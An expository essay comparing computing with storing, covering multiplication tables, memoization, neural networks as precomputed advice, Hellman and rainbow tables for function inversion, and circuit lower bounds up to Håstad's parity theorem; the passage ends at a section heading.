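# Computing versus storing: time-space tradeoffs as an account of memorization in neural networks

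## Storing an answer or working it out

A time-space tradeoff is an exchange between the time a program takes to answer and the storage, or space, it uses. A program can work out each answer when asked, which takes many steps but little storage, or look it up in a stored list, which takes few steps but a lot of storage. Such tradeoffs belong to computational complexity theory, which Arora and Barak (2006) describe in *Complexity Theory* as the study of how much of a computer's resources a given task requires. Time is measured in basic steps rather than seconds, because seconds depend on the machine. Schoolbook multiplication, an example from the lecture notes for Stanford's algorithms course CS161, runs much faster on a computer than by hand, even though the algorithm is the same.

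Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, are an unusual case of the tradeoff between time and space. They have an enormous amount of storage, but their fixed number of layers limits them to a fixed number of sequential steps. When a network gives a correct answer, it may have stored that answer during training, which is called memorization, or it may work the answer out by following a procedure. We can describe this difference in terms of time and space, and multiplication is a convenient example for introducing those terms.

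### The product of two numbers

To compute 423 × 577, the schoolbook method multiplies 423 by each digit of 577, starting from the right, which gives 2,961, 2,961 and 2,115. It then shifts each result one place further left than the last and adds them to get 244,071. Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* (1980) gives the method in six short steps. The core of it is to multiply one digit by another, add the carry and the digit already in that place of the answer, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, and move one place to the left.

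Those six steps work for numbers of three digits or three thousand. An *algorithm* here means a procedure like this one, whose description stays short as the number of inputs it handles grows. Its running time grows, but slowly. Arora and Barak show that multiplying two n-digit numbers this way takes at most 2n² single-digit additions and multiplications, or 18 for our example. Repeatedly adding 423 to itself would also give the right product, but for n-digit numbers that method takes at least n × 10ⁿ⁻¹ operations.

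A *lookup table* stores the answer for every input, so a program can read the answer instead of computing it. Weiss, in *The Small Multiplication Table through the Centuries in Europe*, counts 100 entries in the complete multiplication table for one-digit numbers, from 0 × 0 to 9 × 9. For numbers of up to three digits, the table needs 1,000 × 1,000 entries, or a million. Herwart von Hohenburg published such a table in 1610. According to Roegel (2015), in *A reconstruction of Zimmermann's table of products (1889)*, it gave the products of all numbers from 1 to 1,000 and filled 999 large pages. A reader could find 423 × 577 in one lookup. But each further digit makes the table a hundred times larger, while the written instructions for schoolbook multiplication stay the same length. At ten digits, the table would need 10²⁰ entries, but the schoolbook method would still finish within 200 operations.

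There is a lot of room between these two extremes. The schoolbook method itself relies on a table, since whoever uses it has memorized the one-digit products. (IBM's 1620 computer, on sale from 1959, multiplied in just this way, with the hundred products sitting in its memory.) Knuth also observes that a long number in base 10 is a shorter number in a larger base. A six-digit number is a two-place number in base 1,000, so someone with Herwart's book could run the schoolbook method on blocks of three digits. In general, blocks of k digits need a table of 10²ᵏ entries and (6/k)² lookups for a six-digit product, plus the additions:

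| Digits per block | Entries in the table | Lookups for one six-digit product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4 |
| 6 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 |

The rows all use the same six written steps and differ only in block size. Changing the block size gradually turns the program from what everyone would call an algorithm into what everyone would call a table.

Not every saving in storage costs so much time. A different kind of table, which Roegel (2013), in *A reconstruction of Bürger's table of quarter-squares (1817)*, describes, rests on the identity

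ab = ¼((a + b)² − (a − b)²).

A table of squares can be used to multiply 423 by 577. Their sum is 1,000 and their difference is 154, and the table gives the squares of these as 1,000,000 and 23,716. Subtracting the second square from the first leaves 976,284, and dividing by four gives 244,071 again. For numbers below 1,000, a table of about 2,000 squares replaces the table of a million products, but each multiplication takes one more lookup and a little arithmetic. The smaller table is enough because multiplication has structure, and a table of a million random numbers could not be shrunk this way because it has none.

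### Work done before the question arrives

Somebody had to compute Herwart's million products. *Precomputation* is work that a program or person does once, before any question arrives, storing the results for later use. Whether it saves time overall depends on how many questions follow. If working out a product takes time C, looking one up takes L, and building the table takes P, then the table saves time after P/(C − L) questions. If building the table takes a million multiplications, and a lookup takes a tenth of the time of a multiplication, that is about 1.1 million questions. The table is therefore worth computing for a book with many readers, but not for one clerk.

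With *memoization*, a program works out each result when someone first asks for it and stores it for reuse, so nobody has to guess in advance which answers people will want. The idea goes back to *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (1968), by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Michie insisted that a function, such as multiplication, is distinct from both the rule for evaluating it and a table of its values. Popplestone (1998), in a summary also titled *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, quotes passages in which Michie gives every function a "rule part" and a "rote part" and lets the machine use whichever is expedient on each occasion. Each evaluation by rule adds an entry to the rote part. Michie also allowed the rule to modify itself to agree better with the entries in the rote part, which is close to how people now train neural networks.

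### A neural network in the same terms

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called *layers*. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a grid of stored numbers, then applies a simple fixed function to each result. The stored numbers are the network's *parameters*, or weights. The *width* is the number of operations done in parallel at one step, usually measured by the length of the list. The *serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another, which grows with the number of layers. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output.

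For example, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a language model from the Chinese company Baidu, is a very shallow program with a very large store. *SLEM* (2026) reports that it has 28 layers, a width of 2,560 and 21 billion parameters.

During training, the network processes examples, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to the right ones. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed while the network answers questions, a phase called inference.

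A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with one forward pass for each. Its fixed number of layers limits the sequential steps in a single pass, but it can spread a calculation over many passes by generating a *chain of thought*, which is intermediate text, such as the partial products in a multiplication, that comes before the answer. Each generated token feeds into the next forward pass, so a model with 28 layers that generates 100 tokens can carry out up to 2,800 layers' worth of sequential steps with no additional parameters.

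The correspondence with time and space is fairly direct. Training is precomputation, and the forward pass is the time spent answering. The parameters correspond to what complexity theorists call *advice*, the stored output of precomputation that a program may read while it answers. Karp and Lipton formalized advice with the class P/poly. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2024) defines a problem as belonging to this class if some program can solve it in a number of steps polynomial in the input length n, given a string aₙ whose length is also polynomial in n. The string may depend on n but not on the particular input, just as a network's parameters stay the same whatever the question. The string generally cannot be a table of answers, because a table for inputs of n bits would need 2ⁿ entries, which is more than a string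 of polynomial length can hold.

P/poly ignores the computation needed to produce the advice, but developers have to account for the computation used in training, and they reason about it much as a publisher of tables would. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the language model BLOOM as an example of a large upfront computation that repeated use can justify. Training it took over a million hours of processor time and 433 megawatt-hours of electricity. Alibaba trained its small model Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, which *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) puts at about 1,200 times the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, the amount that makes the best use of a given training budget. The extra training makes sense if a great many people will query the model, since a small network takes little computation to run.

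Chain of thought works out an answer when the model is queried. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes a short correct answer as the cached result of deliberation done during training, and reasoning at answer time as computation that the model's operator must repeat for every user and every query.

### Where the correspondence is loose

In a lookup table, storage is idle until a program needs it. Finding 423 × 577 in Herwart's book means reading one entry and leaving the other 999,999 alone, so a bigger book need not take longer to use. In an ordinary ("dense") network, by contrast, every parameter takes part in every forward pass, and each one requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. Doubling the storage therefore doubles the total arithmetic, though the extra operations can run in parallel without adding serial depth.

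The main exception is the *mixture-of-experts* design, which divides parts of each layer into separate blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the amount of arithmetic scales with the parameters in use, while stored knowledge scales with the total. Still, the ERNIE model above uses about a seventh of its parameters on each token, which is a far larger share than one entry in a million.

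Lookup also uses up serial depth. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that transformers, the standard design for language models, have no built-in lookup operation and have to imitate one by computing. Recognizing a familiar name that spans several tokens takes up several of the early layers. They added a lookup table, Engram, which uses the last few tokens as an address and reads a fixed number of entries regardless of the table's size. They then moved parameters from the experts into the table while keeping total parameters and arithmetic per token constant. Prediction error was lowest with 20 to 25 percent of the idle parameters in the table, and it rose again when the table's share grew beyond that. The gain was small (a loss of 1.7109 against 1.7248), but the best split was about the same at both training budgets they tried.

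A larger version of the model improved more on reasoning than on knowledge. It gained 5.0 points on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, and 3.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the layers that the table freed for other work. If they are right, memorized facts and computed steps compete for the same layers in an ordinary transformer, so we can't simply treat facts as a use of space and steps as a use of time.

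The other gap is in the information available for the precomputation. Whoever compiles a multiplication table knows how to multiply and can fill in every entry, but a network is trained only on examples. Suppose it trains on 10,000 of the million products of three-digit numbers. A table built from those examples would give the same answers on them as a network that had learned the schoolbook method, but it would be blank for the other 990,000 products, which the network could still compute.

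Complexity theory has a precise version of this gap. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, define a class of problems that a program can solve quickly given a modest number of labelled examples, and call the examples "a restricted form of randomized advice string". In one of their constructions, the answers to an easy problem are either left as they are or reversed, depending on a yes-or-no fact for each input length that no program can compute. One labelled example is enough to tell whether the answers are reversed. The paper left open whether examples are always as good as advice. Pérez-Guijarro proved that they are not, because for any fixed method of drawing examples, some problems can be solved with short advice but not with a modest number of examples.

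The theorem does not cover training data arranged by someone who knows the advice and can choose how often each example appears. That person can encode the advice string in the frequencies by making an example twice as common wherever the string has a 1. The learner can then recover the string by counting examples, without using the labels. The theorem does mean that "parameters are advice" is too strong a claim for a network trained on whatever examples were available, because the advice in its parameters had to be inferred.

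With those reservations, the correspondence raises two questions. The first is whether having a fixed number of layers makes networks more likely to learn *table-like solutions*, whose storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of distinct inputs they handle. A fixed number of layers limits what a network can compute, and a network that cannot take more steps might have to store more answers. But it might also find a *parallel algorithm*, which does many steps at once and few in sequence, and is far smaller than a table. For example, the nine products of digits in 423 × 577 do not depend on one another, so a network could compute them all at the same time.

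The other question is whether the distinction between an algorithm and a lookup table still holds. The block sizes in the table above run from the schoolbook method to a complete list of answers, with no obvious point at which the algorithm ends. Perhaps the two terms just name the ends of a scale, and asking which one a network has learned is a confused question. Or perhaps the scale makes the question exact, because we can measure how fast the storage has to grow as the numbers get longer.

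## Precomputation: how stored work shortens running time

Michie's memo functions, which store each result when they first compute it, can save work even within a single question. The Fibonacci numbers start with 1 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. If a program simply follows this definition, it gets the 30th number by computing the 29th and the 28th. But the 29th also requires the 28th, which the program computes again from scratch. This duplication compounds at every level below, so the program performs 832,039 additions. With memoization it performs 28, but has to store 30 numbers.

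### When a stored result pays for itself

A program that runs for years can't keep everything it computes, so it needs a rule for what to keep. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (Qiu, Wang and Xu, 2026) derives such a rule for systems that answer queries by reasoning from stored facts. It measures work by *derivation depth*, the number of steps needed to get from the facts already available to the answer.

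Suppose an answer has depth d, takes ℓ bits to store, and will be needed f times. Storing one bit costs as much as ρ steps of computation, and a lookup takes c steps. Deriving the answer afresh costs d steps per use. Storing it costs

ρℓ/f + d/f + c

steps per use, where the middle term is the one derivation needed to fill the entry. Multiplying by f shows that storing is cheaper when

f(d − c) > ρℓ + d.

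Storing an answer is worthwhile only if the work saved per use, multiplied by how often the answer is used, exceeds the resources needed to compute it once and store it.

Suppose a system has a million facts, an answer takes 100 steps to derive, and looking up an answer or storing one bit takes one step. Picking one fact out of a million takes about 20 bits, and in the cases that Qiu and colleagues analyse, an answer contains roughly that much information for each step of its derivation. The 100-step answer therefore takes about 2,000 bits to store. Deriving and storing it takes about 2,100 steps, and each lookup saves 99, so storing it reduces the total work after about 21 uses. The threshold would be nearly the same for an answer that takes twice as many steps to derive, because the storage and the work saved per use would both roughly double.

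This holds only for answers that can't be written much more briefly than their derivations, and many can. Storing is most useful for short answers that take a long time to find. If the 100 steps end in a 20-bit number, for example, the threshold falls to 120/99, so storing is better from the second use.

A stored result can also be a step toward other answers, so the value of an entry depends on what else is stored. Qiu and colleagues suggest filling a fixed amount of storage by repeatedly adding the entry that saves the most steps per bit. If each entry saves less as the store fills up, a version of this method achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible saving.

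### Checkpoints along a chain

Function inversion is an extreme case of a short answer that takes a long time to find. Given an output y of an easily computed function f, the task is to find an input x with f(x) = y. For example, a website may store a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, and a thief who steals the hashes has to invert the hash function to recover the passwords.

Suppose f has N possible inputs and no exploitable structure, and the task is to find an input that produces a given output. There are two obvious methods. One is to try every input, which takes up to N steps and almost no storage. The other is to compute every output in advance and store the input-output pairs, which takes N entries of storage but then only one lookup for each output. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, published the first general method that falls between these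 two in both time and storage.

The easiest functions to invert this way are permutations, which give every input a different output. Suppose f permutes a million points in a single cycle, so that applying it repeatedly visits every point before returning to the start. Precomputation goes around the cycle once and stores every thousandth point as a checkpoint, along with the checkpoint before it. To invert y, the program applies f repeatedly, starting from y, until it reaches a checkpoint. It then jumps back to the previous checkpoint and applies f from there until the output is y. The last input it used is x.

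If y lies 300 steps before a checkpoint, the first walk takes 300 steps and the second takes 700. A thousand entries therefore replace a table of a million, and each search takes about a thousand steps. If checkpoints are k steps apart, the store needs N/k entries and a search takes k steps, so the storage S times the time T is always N. When k is 1, the store is a complete lookup table.

### When chains run together

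Most functions are not permutations. If f assigns outputs at random to a million inputs, about 368,000 points are never outputs, and others are the output of several inputs. Two walks that reach the same point follow the same path from then on. A single long walk doesn't help either, because after little more than a thousand steps it typically returns to a point it has already visited and then loops.

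Hellman used many short chains instead. In precomputation, the program picks m random starting points, applies f to each of them t times in a row, and stores only the start and end of each chain. To invert y, the program applies f to y repeatedly, up to t times, checking after each step whether it has reached a stored endpoint. If so, it goes to the start of that chain and walks forward, looking for the point just before y. Sometimes there is no such point, because the walk from y joined the chain partway along. These false alarms increase the expected work by at most about half.

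Merging limits how much one table can cover. The m chains contain about mt points, so each step of a new chain lands on an existing point with probability mt/N. Over t steps, the expected number of collisions is mt²/N. Once mt² reaches N, a new chain will probably merge with an old one and add few new points. With a million inputs, 100 chains of 100 steps reach this limit. About 80 percent of their points are distinct, so the table covers about 8,000 inputs, or 0.8 percent.

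The remedy is to build more tables, each with its own fixed way of rearranging an output before feeding it back into f. Chains in different tables can still pass through the same point, but they separate at the next step. With t tables of m chains each, the storage is S = mt. The search takes t steps in each of t tables, so T = t². Since mt² = N,

S²T = m²t² × t² = (mt²)² = N².

Setting m = t = N^(1/3) gives S = T = N^(2/3). For a million inputs, that is 10,000 entries and 10,000 steps, both ten times as many as for the single cycle. A hundred tables would cover only a little over half of the inputs, but adding more raises the coverage. In a test on a cipher reduced to 1,024 keys, Hellman built 20 tables, each with ten chains of ten steps, and they covered 81.3 percent of the keys.

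Precomputation still has to visit about N points, even though it stores far fewer. Hellman estimated the cost for the full Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has 56-bit keys. A $4 million machine would spend about a year on precomputation and then find 100 keys a day for around $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by exhaustive search.

### Rainbow tables and salt

*Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Oechslin, 2003) introduced *rainbow tables*, which change the rearrangement at every step of a chain instead of from table to table. Two chains that collide merge only if they collide at the same step, so one large table can replace t small ones. The step at which y occurs is unknown, so the program tries the last step, then the one before, and so on. Each try requires a walk one step longer than the previous one, for a total of t(t − 1)/2 steps, about half as many as t separate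 tables need.

Oechslin tested the method on an old Windows scheme that splits each password into seven-character halves and hashes them separately, which leaves about 137 billion possibilities for an alphanumeric half. With 1.4 gigabytes of tables, the program cracked 99.9 percent of these hashes in 13.6 seconds, compared with 101 seconds for the best earlier method. Most of the speedup came from having fewer false alarms and spending less computation on each one.

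Rainbow tables improved the constants but did not change the tradeoff curve S²T = N². *Prism Tables* (Naor and Sieradzki, 2026) improves on that curve slightly. Most of the search time goes into following wrong guesses to the end of a chain, so the paper adds compact filters at intermediate steps that record approximately which points the stored chains pass through. A filter never rejects a correct guess and rejects at least half of the wrong ones, so the search usually abandons a wrong guess early. This cuts the search time by a factor of about log N. In tests with up to 2³² inputs, the program needed between a third and a half as many evaluations of f.

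All these tables depend on everyone using the same f. *Salting* removes that condition. For each password, the system draws a random value called the salt, hashes the two together, and stores the salt next to the hash. The input to the function is now a password and a salt, so the set of possible inputs is much larger. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) points out that the difficulty of building these tables depends on the number of possible inputs, not the number of outputs.

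In practice an attacker needs a separate table for each salt. With a 16-bit salt, the 1.4 gigabytes above become 65,536 sets of tables, or about 92 terabytes, and every further bit doubles that. The attacker loses the benefit of doing the work in advance. In the break-even rule, f drops to about one, because few users share a salt. Salting doesn't slow down logins or make it harder to try every password against one stolen hash, since the attacker can read the salt.

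Unsalted systems remain vulnerable. Naor and Sieradzki report that in January 2026 the security company Mandiant released rainbow tables for Net-NTLMv1, an outdated Windows login protocol.

### How good the tables could get

The curve S²T = N² applies to functions that behave randomly. If f instead sends half of its inputs to the same output, about half of the chains land there at every step and merge. In 1991 Fiat and Naor solved this problem by storing outputs that have very many inputs in a separate list, with one input for each, and making the chains bypass them. Their method inverts every function, on the curve S³T = N³. *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion*, by Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, later improved this to S²T² = N³ for searches that take more steps than there are stored entries.

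The method also has uses outside cryptography. *Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find all the pairs in a list of numbers that add up to a given total. The function takes two positions in the list and returns the sum of the numbers there, so inverting it at that total finds the pairs.

Yao proved in 1990 that no method can beat ST = N by more than a constant factor, even for permutations. Gajulapalli, Golovnev and King (2024), in *On the Power of Adaptivity for Function Inversion*, give a short version of the argument for programs whose *queries*, the points at which they evaluate f, depend only on y. For any N/2T outputs, with T queries each, the program evaluates f on at most half of all the points, and some permutations put all the answers for those outputs in the other half. The queries return the same values however the answers are arranged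 there, so only the stored advice can distinguish the arrangements. This takes about log N bits for each chosen output, or roughly N/2T entries in total.

The known curves compare as follows, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

| Bound | Curve | Balanced point, S = T | For a million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method for permutations | ST = N | N^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Chain tables for random functions | S²T = N² | N^(2/3) | 10,000 |
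| Fiat and Naor's method for every function | S³T = N³ | N^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Yao's lower bound for all of these | ST = N | N^(1/2) | 1,000 |

For permutations, the method and the lower bound agree. For other functions, the gap between them is large enough to matter in practice. With 128-bit keys, the lower bound of N^(1/2) is 2⁶⁴ steps, while the method's N^(2/3) is about 2⁸⁵, over two million times as many. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul closed the gap for searches of at most about log N/log log N steps, but searches this short require a store nearly as large as the full table.

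It is hard both to prove stronger limits on function inversion and to find better methods. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2018), in *The Function-Inversion Problem*, showed that ruling out even S = T = N^0.51 would prove new lower bounds on circuits, which complexity theorists have struggled to do since the 1970s. Barkan, Biham and Shamir proved that S²T = N² is the best possible curve, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of methods that includes rainbow tables, so a much better method would have to come from outside that class. Random functions may still turn out to be no harder to invert than permutations.

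### Queries chosen all at once

Each point on a chain is computed from the one before, so extra processors don't help a program reach the hundredth point any sooner. This kind of search is *adaptive*, meaning each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones. A *non-adaptive* program has to choose all its queries at once, using only y and the stored advice, so it can run them all in parallel.

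Golovnev and colleagues found a non-adaptive method that beats the trivial one of storing part of the table and trying every input left out. For each output, their method stores the first few bits of x, and the program tries every way of completing them. With 2²⁰ inputs, storing 10 of the 20 bits leaves 1,024 candidates to try at once. The stored bits still take up half as much space as a full table, about 10.5 million bits. If the function is a single cycle, checkpoints 1,024 steps apart need the same number of queries and only about 41,000 bits.

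Golovnev and colleagues also proved that their method is essentially the best possible for non-adaptive programs, whose queries depend on y alone, if those programs can only answer with a point they have queried. Much less is known about non-adaptive programs that can give other answers. Gajulapalli and colleagues proved that they need more storage than adaptive programs, by at least a factor of about log T. The best known non-adaptive program is still the trivial one, so the true gap may be far larger.

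The evidence is stronger for the *discrete logarithm*, a related problem in which the task is to recover d from gᵈ, where g is a known element of a group. Suppose the group has N = 10¹² elements. A classic method, baby-step giant-step, writes d as 1,000,000i + j, with i and j both below a million. It stores gʲ for every j, then divides gᵈ by g^(1,000,000i) for every i and looks for each result among the stored values. The million divisions don't depend on one another, so the method is non-adaptive.

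Adaptive methods with precomputation reach the curve ST² = N, which allows 10,000 entries and 10,000 steps when N is 10¹². Dinur, Keller and Marmor (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations*, proved that non-adaptive methods need about √N queries unless the stored advice is longer than about √N bits. With the same 10,000 entries, a non-adaptive program would need about a million queries. The proof covers methods that work in any group, so a program that exploits the structure of a particular group could do better.

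A chain table replaces only part of the computation with storage, and the steps along each chain must run in sequence. Separate processors can search the separate tables in parallel, as Hellman noted. In the example with a million inputs, a hundred processors would cut the search from 10,000 sequential steps to about 100. Going below that requires shorter chains, which need more storage. Since mt² = N, the storage mt equals N/t, so halving the chain length doubles the storage. Chains of 10 steps would need 100,000 entries instead of 10,000, and chains of one step would need the full million.

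## Circuit size and depth: what a table costs

Extra processors speed up a search through chain tables only until the steps along a single chain become the bottleneck. To describe such limits, complexity theorists count the total work and the sequential steps separately, using *Boolean circuits*. A circuit turns a fixed number of input bits into an output bit through simple operations called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses a single bit. Each gate reads input bits or the outputs of earlier gates. There are no loops, so each gate acts once per question.

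The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. *Boolean Circuits*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, counts only the AND and OR gates. This makes little difference, because moving every NOT gate down to the inputs at most doubles the size.

If every gate takes the same time and acts as soon as its inputs are ready, a circuit's depth is its running time and its size is the amount of hardware. A circuit has no separate memory, so whatever it stores is in the choice of gates and the wiring between them. The tradeoff between time and storage therefore becomes a tradeoff between depth and size.

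### A table in two levels

The majority function of three bits outputs 1 if at least two of the bits are 1. Its table has eight rows, and the output is 1 in four of them: 011, 101, 110 and 111. For row 011, an AND gate takes the negated first bit and the unchanged second and third bits, so it outputs 1 only on that row. Three more AND gates do the same for 101, 110 and 111, and an OR gate combines the four results. The circuit has five gates and depth two.

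The same method works for any function of n bits. It uses one AND gate for each row with output 1, plus one OR gate, so it needs at most 2ⁿ + 1 gates. The resulting circuit is the lookup table in hardware. It answers in two steps however complicated the function is, but every AND gate compares its row with the input each time, whereas a reader of Herwart's book looked at one entry.

The two-level circuit needs gates that can take any number of inputs. With two-input gates, a table becomes a tree of selectors, in which the first bit picks one half of the table, the second bit picks half of that, and so on. *Syntactic sugar, and computing every function* (2019), a textbook chapter, builds each selector from four gates. A table for 20-bit inputs then takes about 4.2 million gates, and the depth grows with the number of bits.

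Most tables barely shrink, but some shrink easily. For the majority of three bits, an AND gate that reads only the first two bits covers both rows 110 and 111. Three such gates, one for each pair of bits, and an OR gate are enough, so four gates replace five.

### Counting the circuits

In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Claude Shannon studied how to find the best circuit for a given task and proved that most functions have no small circuit. He did this by comparing the number of functions with the number of small circuits, without examining any particular function.

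A function of n bits has a table of 2ⁿ rows, each with output 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. For 20 bits, that is 2^1,048,576.

To count the circuits, we can ask how many bits it takes to write one down. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, give an economical way to do this for circuits of S two-input gates:

- There are 16 possible operations on two bits, so naming a gate's operation takes 4 bits.
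- The S gates have 2S inputs between them. In a suitable order, the result of every gate except the last passes directly to the gate that uses it first, which fills S − 1 of these inputs.
- Each of the other S + 1 inputs needs an address, which names an input bit or an earlier gate. For 20 input bits and up to about 65,000 gates, an address takes 16 bits.
- One more bit for each operation and each address tells them apart.

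The total is about 22 bits per gate. A circuit of 47,000 gates therefore takes about 1,034,000 bits to describe, and there are at most about 2^1,034,000 circuits of that size or smaller. Even if they all computed different functions, they would cover fewer than one in 2^14,000 of the functions of 20 bits.

For larger n, the address is close to n bits long and takes up nearly all of the description. Circuits with noticeably fewer than 2ⁿ/n gates are then so few that they can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions, so almost every function needs about 2ⁿ/n gates.

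The apparent saving of a factor of n over the table comes from counting gates instead of bits. Each gate takes about n bits to write down, so 2ⁿ/n gates take about 2ⁿ bits, which is the length of the table's output column. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) describes this as a compression ratio that approaches 1.

### Lupanov's construction

Shannon also proved that 2ⁿ⁺²/n gates are always enough, which is about four times the lower bound. In 1958 Oleg Lupanov closed the gap with a construction that works for every function.

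We can write the table as a grid, in which some input bits choose the row and the others choose the column. For a function of 20 bits, seven bits can choose among 128 rows and thirteen among 8,192 columns. We cut the grid into 16 horizontal bands of eight rows, so that each column within a band is a strip of eight bits. There are only 256 different strips of that length, so many of the 8,192 columns in a band must be repeats, and the circuit can handle all columns with the same strip together.

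By Frandsen and Miltersen's count, identifying the row and column that the input selects takes 16,640 gates. Grouping the columns by strip takes one gate per column in each band, or 131,072 in all. Another 4,096 gates group the rows in which each strip has a 1, and 8,192 gates combine the two groupings into an answer. The total is 160,000 gates, compared with 4.2 million for the tree of selectors.

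Most of the gates go into the columns, with one gate per column in each band. Making the bands taller reduces the number of bands, and so the number of these gates, but each extra row doubles the number of possible strips. The best height is slightly below n, which brings the total to about 2ⁿ/n gates. At 20 bits, most functions need 47,000 gates and 160,000 are enough for all of them, but the ratio between the two bounds approaches 1 as n grows.

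Lupanov's circuit is still a table. It exploits only the repetition that every table of that size must contain, whatever the function. Almost all functions require a circuit nearly as large.

### The exceptions

Functions with small circuits are therefore very rare, although they include most of the functions that people use. Two n-bit numbers can be added with 9n two-input gates, and schoolbook multiplication takes a number of gates proportional to n². By the count above, circuits of up to 1,000 gates compute at most about 2^16,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits. Each output bit of the sum of two ten-bit numbers is one of these functions and needs at most 90 gates.

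Counting arguments prove that hard functions are common but don't identify one. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) puts the best proven lower bound for a specific function in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, at only about 3.1n gates for n input bits. So when a task seems to need a table, usually nobody can prove that it does. Finding the smallest circuit for a given table is also difficult. Much stronger lower bounds are known for circuits of fixed depth, and the standard example is parity.

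### Parity of 20 bits

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. A table listing the parity of every 20-bit string has 1,048,576 rows. But a circuit can also compute parity in pieces, because the parity of the whole string is the parity of the parities of its parts.

Suppose we split the string into five blocks of four bits. Each block needs a table of 16 rows, and a table of 32 rows combines the five results, for a total of 112 rows. At the other extreme, we can use only two-bit tables, which have four rows each. Ten tables reduce the 20 bits to ten, five more reduce those to five, and another four reduce the five to one. That makes 19 tables in five levels, with 76 rows in total.

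| Arrangement | Levels of tables | Rows in all |
|---|---|---|
| One 20-bit table | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| Five 4-bit tables feeding one 5-bit table | 2 | 112 |
| Nine 3-bit tables and one 2-bit table | 3 | 76 |
| Nineteen 2-bit tables | 5 | 76 |

The first extra level removes 1,048,464 rows, and all further levels together remove only 36 more. A machine that can take only a few sequential steps doesn't need the full table here, because two levels of small tables are almost as compact as five. The nineteen tables are a parallel algorithm, and the arrangement with 112 rows is nearly one too.

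The same thing happens when we count gates. At depth two, no function of 20 bits needs more gates than parity. Suppose an AND gate in such a circuit ignored one of the bits. When the gate outputs 1, flipping that bit would leave both its output and the circuit's answer at 1, even though the parity had changed. Every AND gate must therefore read all 20 bits, so it outputs 1 for only one row of the table, and the circuit needs 524,288 AND gates.

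At depth three, 97 gates are enough. In each block of four bits, a separate AND gate detects each of the 16 possible rows. The five-bit table on top can be an AND of 16 OR gates, each of which rules out one row where the answer is 0. The OR gates that would otherwise complete the four-bit tables merge into these 16, which saves a level. The total is 80 AND gates for the five blocks, 16 OR gates and the final AND gate.

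### Håstad's bound

The same block construction works for any number of bits n and any fixed depth d. With blocks of about n^(1/(d−1)) bits, it gives a circuit of at most roughly

n × 2^(n^(1/(d−1)))

gates. For a million bits, the exponent n^(1/(d−1)) is 1,000,000 at depth two, 1,000 at depth three, 100 at depth four and 10 at depth seven.

In *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, Johan Håstad proved that no other construction does much better. For large n, every depth-d circuit for parity has size at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), where c is a positive constant. At any fixed depth, the size therefore grows faster than any polynomial in n. To keep the size polynomial, the depth has to grow at a rate of about log n/log log n.

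The proof removes one level of the circuit at a time. It first fixes most of the input bits at random. A single 0 makes an AND gate output 0, and a single 1 makes an OR gate output 1, so many gates near the inputs become constant and others keep only a few inputs. The remaining circuit still computes parity, or its negation, on the unfixed bits.

Rewriting an AND of ORs as an OR of ANDs can make it exponentially larger, but Håstad's main lemma, now known as the *switching lemma*, shows that the rewritten version is almost always small after the random fixing. Suppose each OR gate has at most t inputs and each bit stays free with probability p. The chance that the rewritten version needs an AND gate with s or more inputs is less than about (5pt)ˢ. With t = 10, p = 1/100 and s = 20, this is less than one in a million. The rewriting gives two neighbouring levels the same kind of gate, so they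 merge into one.

Repeating this eventually leaves a circuit of depth two. If the original circuit was too small, its gates now read fewer bits than remain free. Such a circuit cannot compute parity, by the earlier argument about flipping a bit.

Furst, Saxe and Sipser introduced random fixing in the early 1980s, and Yao used it to prove the first exponential bounds. Håstad found the right exponent, 1/(d − 1), with his own version of the argument. In *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) confirmed this exponent by directing AI coding agents to write out the argument for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

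The bound applies to large inputs. With Håstad's constants, it is vacuous for 20-bit inputs, so we can't use it to determine whether 97 gates is the minimum at depth three.

### What one level is worth

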